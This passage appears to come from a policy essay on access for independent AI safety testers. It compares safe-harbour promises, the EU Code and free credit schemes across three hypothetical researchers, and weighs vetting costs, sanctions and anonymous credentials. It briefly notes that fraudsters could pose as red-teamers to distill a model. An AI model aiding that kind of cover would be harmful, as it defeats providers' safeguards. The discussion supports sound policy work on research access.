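| Promise not to suspend | Little use without an account | Helps if someone vouches for her or the provider accepts her form | Helps if the research caused the suspension |
| EU Code | Can apply, but the provider may refuse because of location | Can apply, and experience may replace papers | Can apply |
| Free credits | No | Not from OpenAI without an affiliation, possibly from Anthropic | Possible from both |
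| Main remaining barrier | Regional rules | Lack of an institution | Identity check |

The tester in Beijing gains the least. A safe harbour doesn't help her because she can't open an account, and both credit schemes exclude her country. The Code doesn't exclude her, but it doesn't require providers to lift their regional limits. It does allow access on the provider's premises, "including transport", so a company could invite her to a supported country to test a model. OpenAI might be able to do this, but Anthropic would have to make an exception because its policy bars organisations based in China wherever their staff are.

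Her colleague in Nairobi has no publications, but this is less of a problem than she might expect. The Code's suggested qualifications for evaluation teams include a PhD, publications, equivalent research or engineering experience, or three years of work in a relevant field. Her main difficulty is working alone. If she joined a small research non-profit, she could apply for OpenAI's credits, and the organisation could vouch for her.

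The Russian in Berlin formally qualifies for nearly everything. But if a provider closes his account because of his passport, a promise to protect good-faith research doesn't obviously apply, since the closure had nothing to do with his research. Advance vetting could still help him indirectly. If his university confirmed that he lives and works in Berlin, the provider would have better evidence of his location than his passport.

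### Would abusers use it as cover?

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals couldn't gain the protection of a safe harbour just by calling themselves red-teamers. Protection depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards, and someone who breaks the rules gets none. A company could also keep its filters on, and its model could still refuse requests.

This works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions. If a provider leaves a flagged researcher's account open during a two-day review, and he turns out to be distilling the model, he has had two more days to collect answers. Fraudsters already exploit educational accounts and security research programmes, so they would probably try this route too. The paper's sketch lets a provider that still has concerns suspend a registered account before contacting the institution. That would interrupt some honest studies,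 but the testers could get their accounts back. The paper concedes that more evidence is needed on how to balance wider testing against misuse.

Vetting also costs money. If Anthropic got 3,000 applications in a week and spent ten minutes on each, it would need 500 hours, or about 12 full-time staff. Reviewing forms only when software flags an account would be far cheaper. If it flagged 2% of applicants, staff would need ten hours to read 60 forms. Universities could do some of the work, but they would want to know how much liability they were accepting.

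A provider can't waive sanctions or export laws, just as it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. These laws don't explain every country missing from providers' lists, though. Anthropic leaves out Ethiopia, but OpenAI and Google offer their APIs there, so Anthropic could probably make an exception for an Ethiopian safety researcher. All three leave out Iran and North Korea, where a government licence may be the only route to access.

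### Proving less than a full identity

Vetting through a university could help testers who could pass an identity check but would rather stay anonymous. If the university chose its own researchers and gave them access through its keys, the provider would need to know only which university was responsible, and the university could identify the person if something went wrong. The paper's registration form asks for the researcher's name, so that version of the proposal offers much less privacy.

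A digital credential could in principle do the same for someone without a university. A trusted issuer, such as a German public authority, can certify that a person lives in Germany, and cryptography lets the holder prove this without showing her name or nationality. The Russian in Berlin could then show that he meets Anthropic's location rule without showing his passport. The credential wouldn't reveal who owns his employer, and a provider that screens names against sanctions lists would need the issuer to do that screening instead. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts digital IDs, so for now he has to photograph a physical document.
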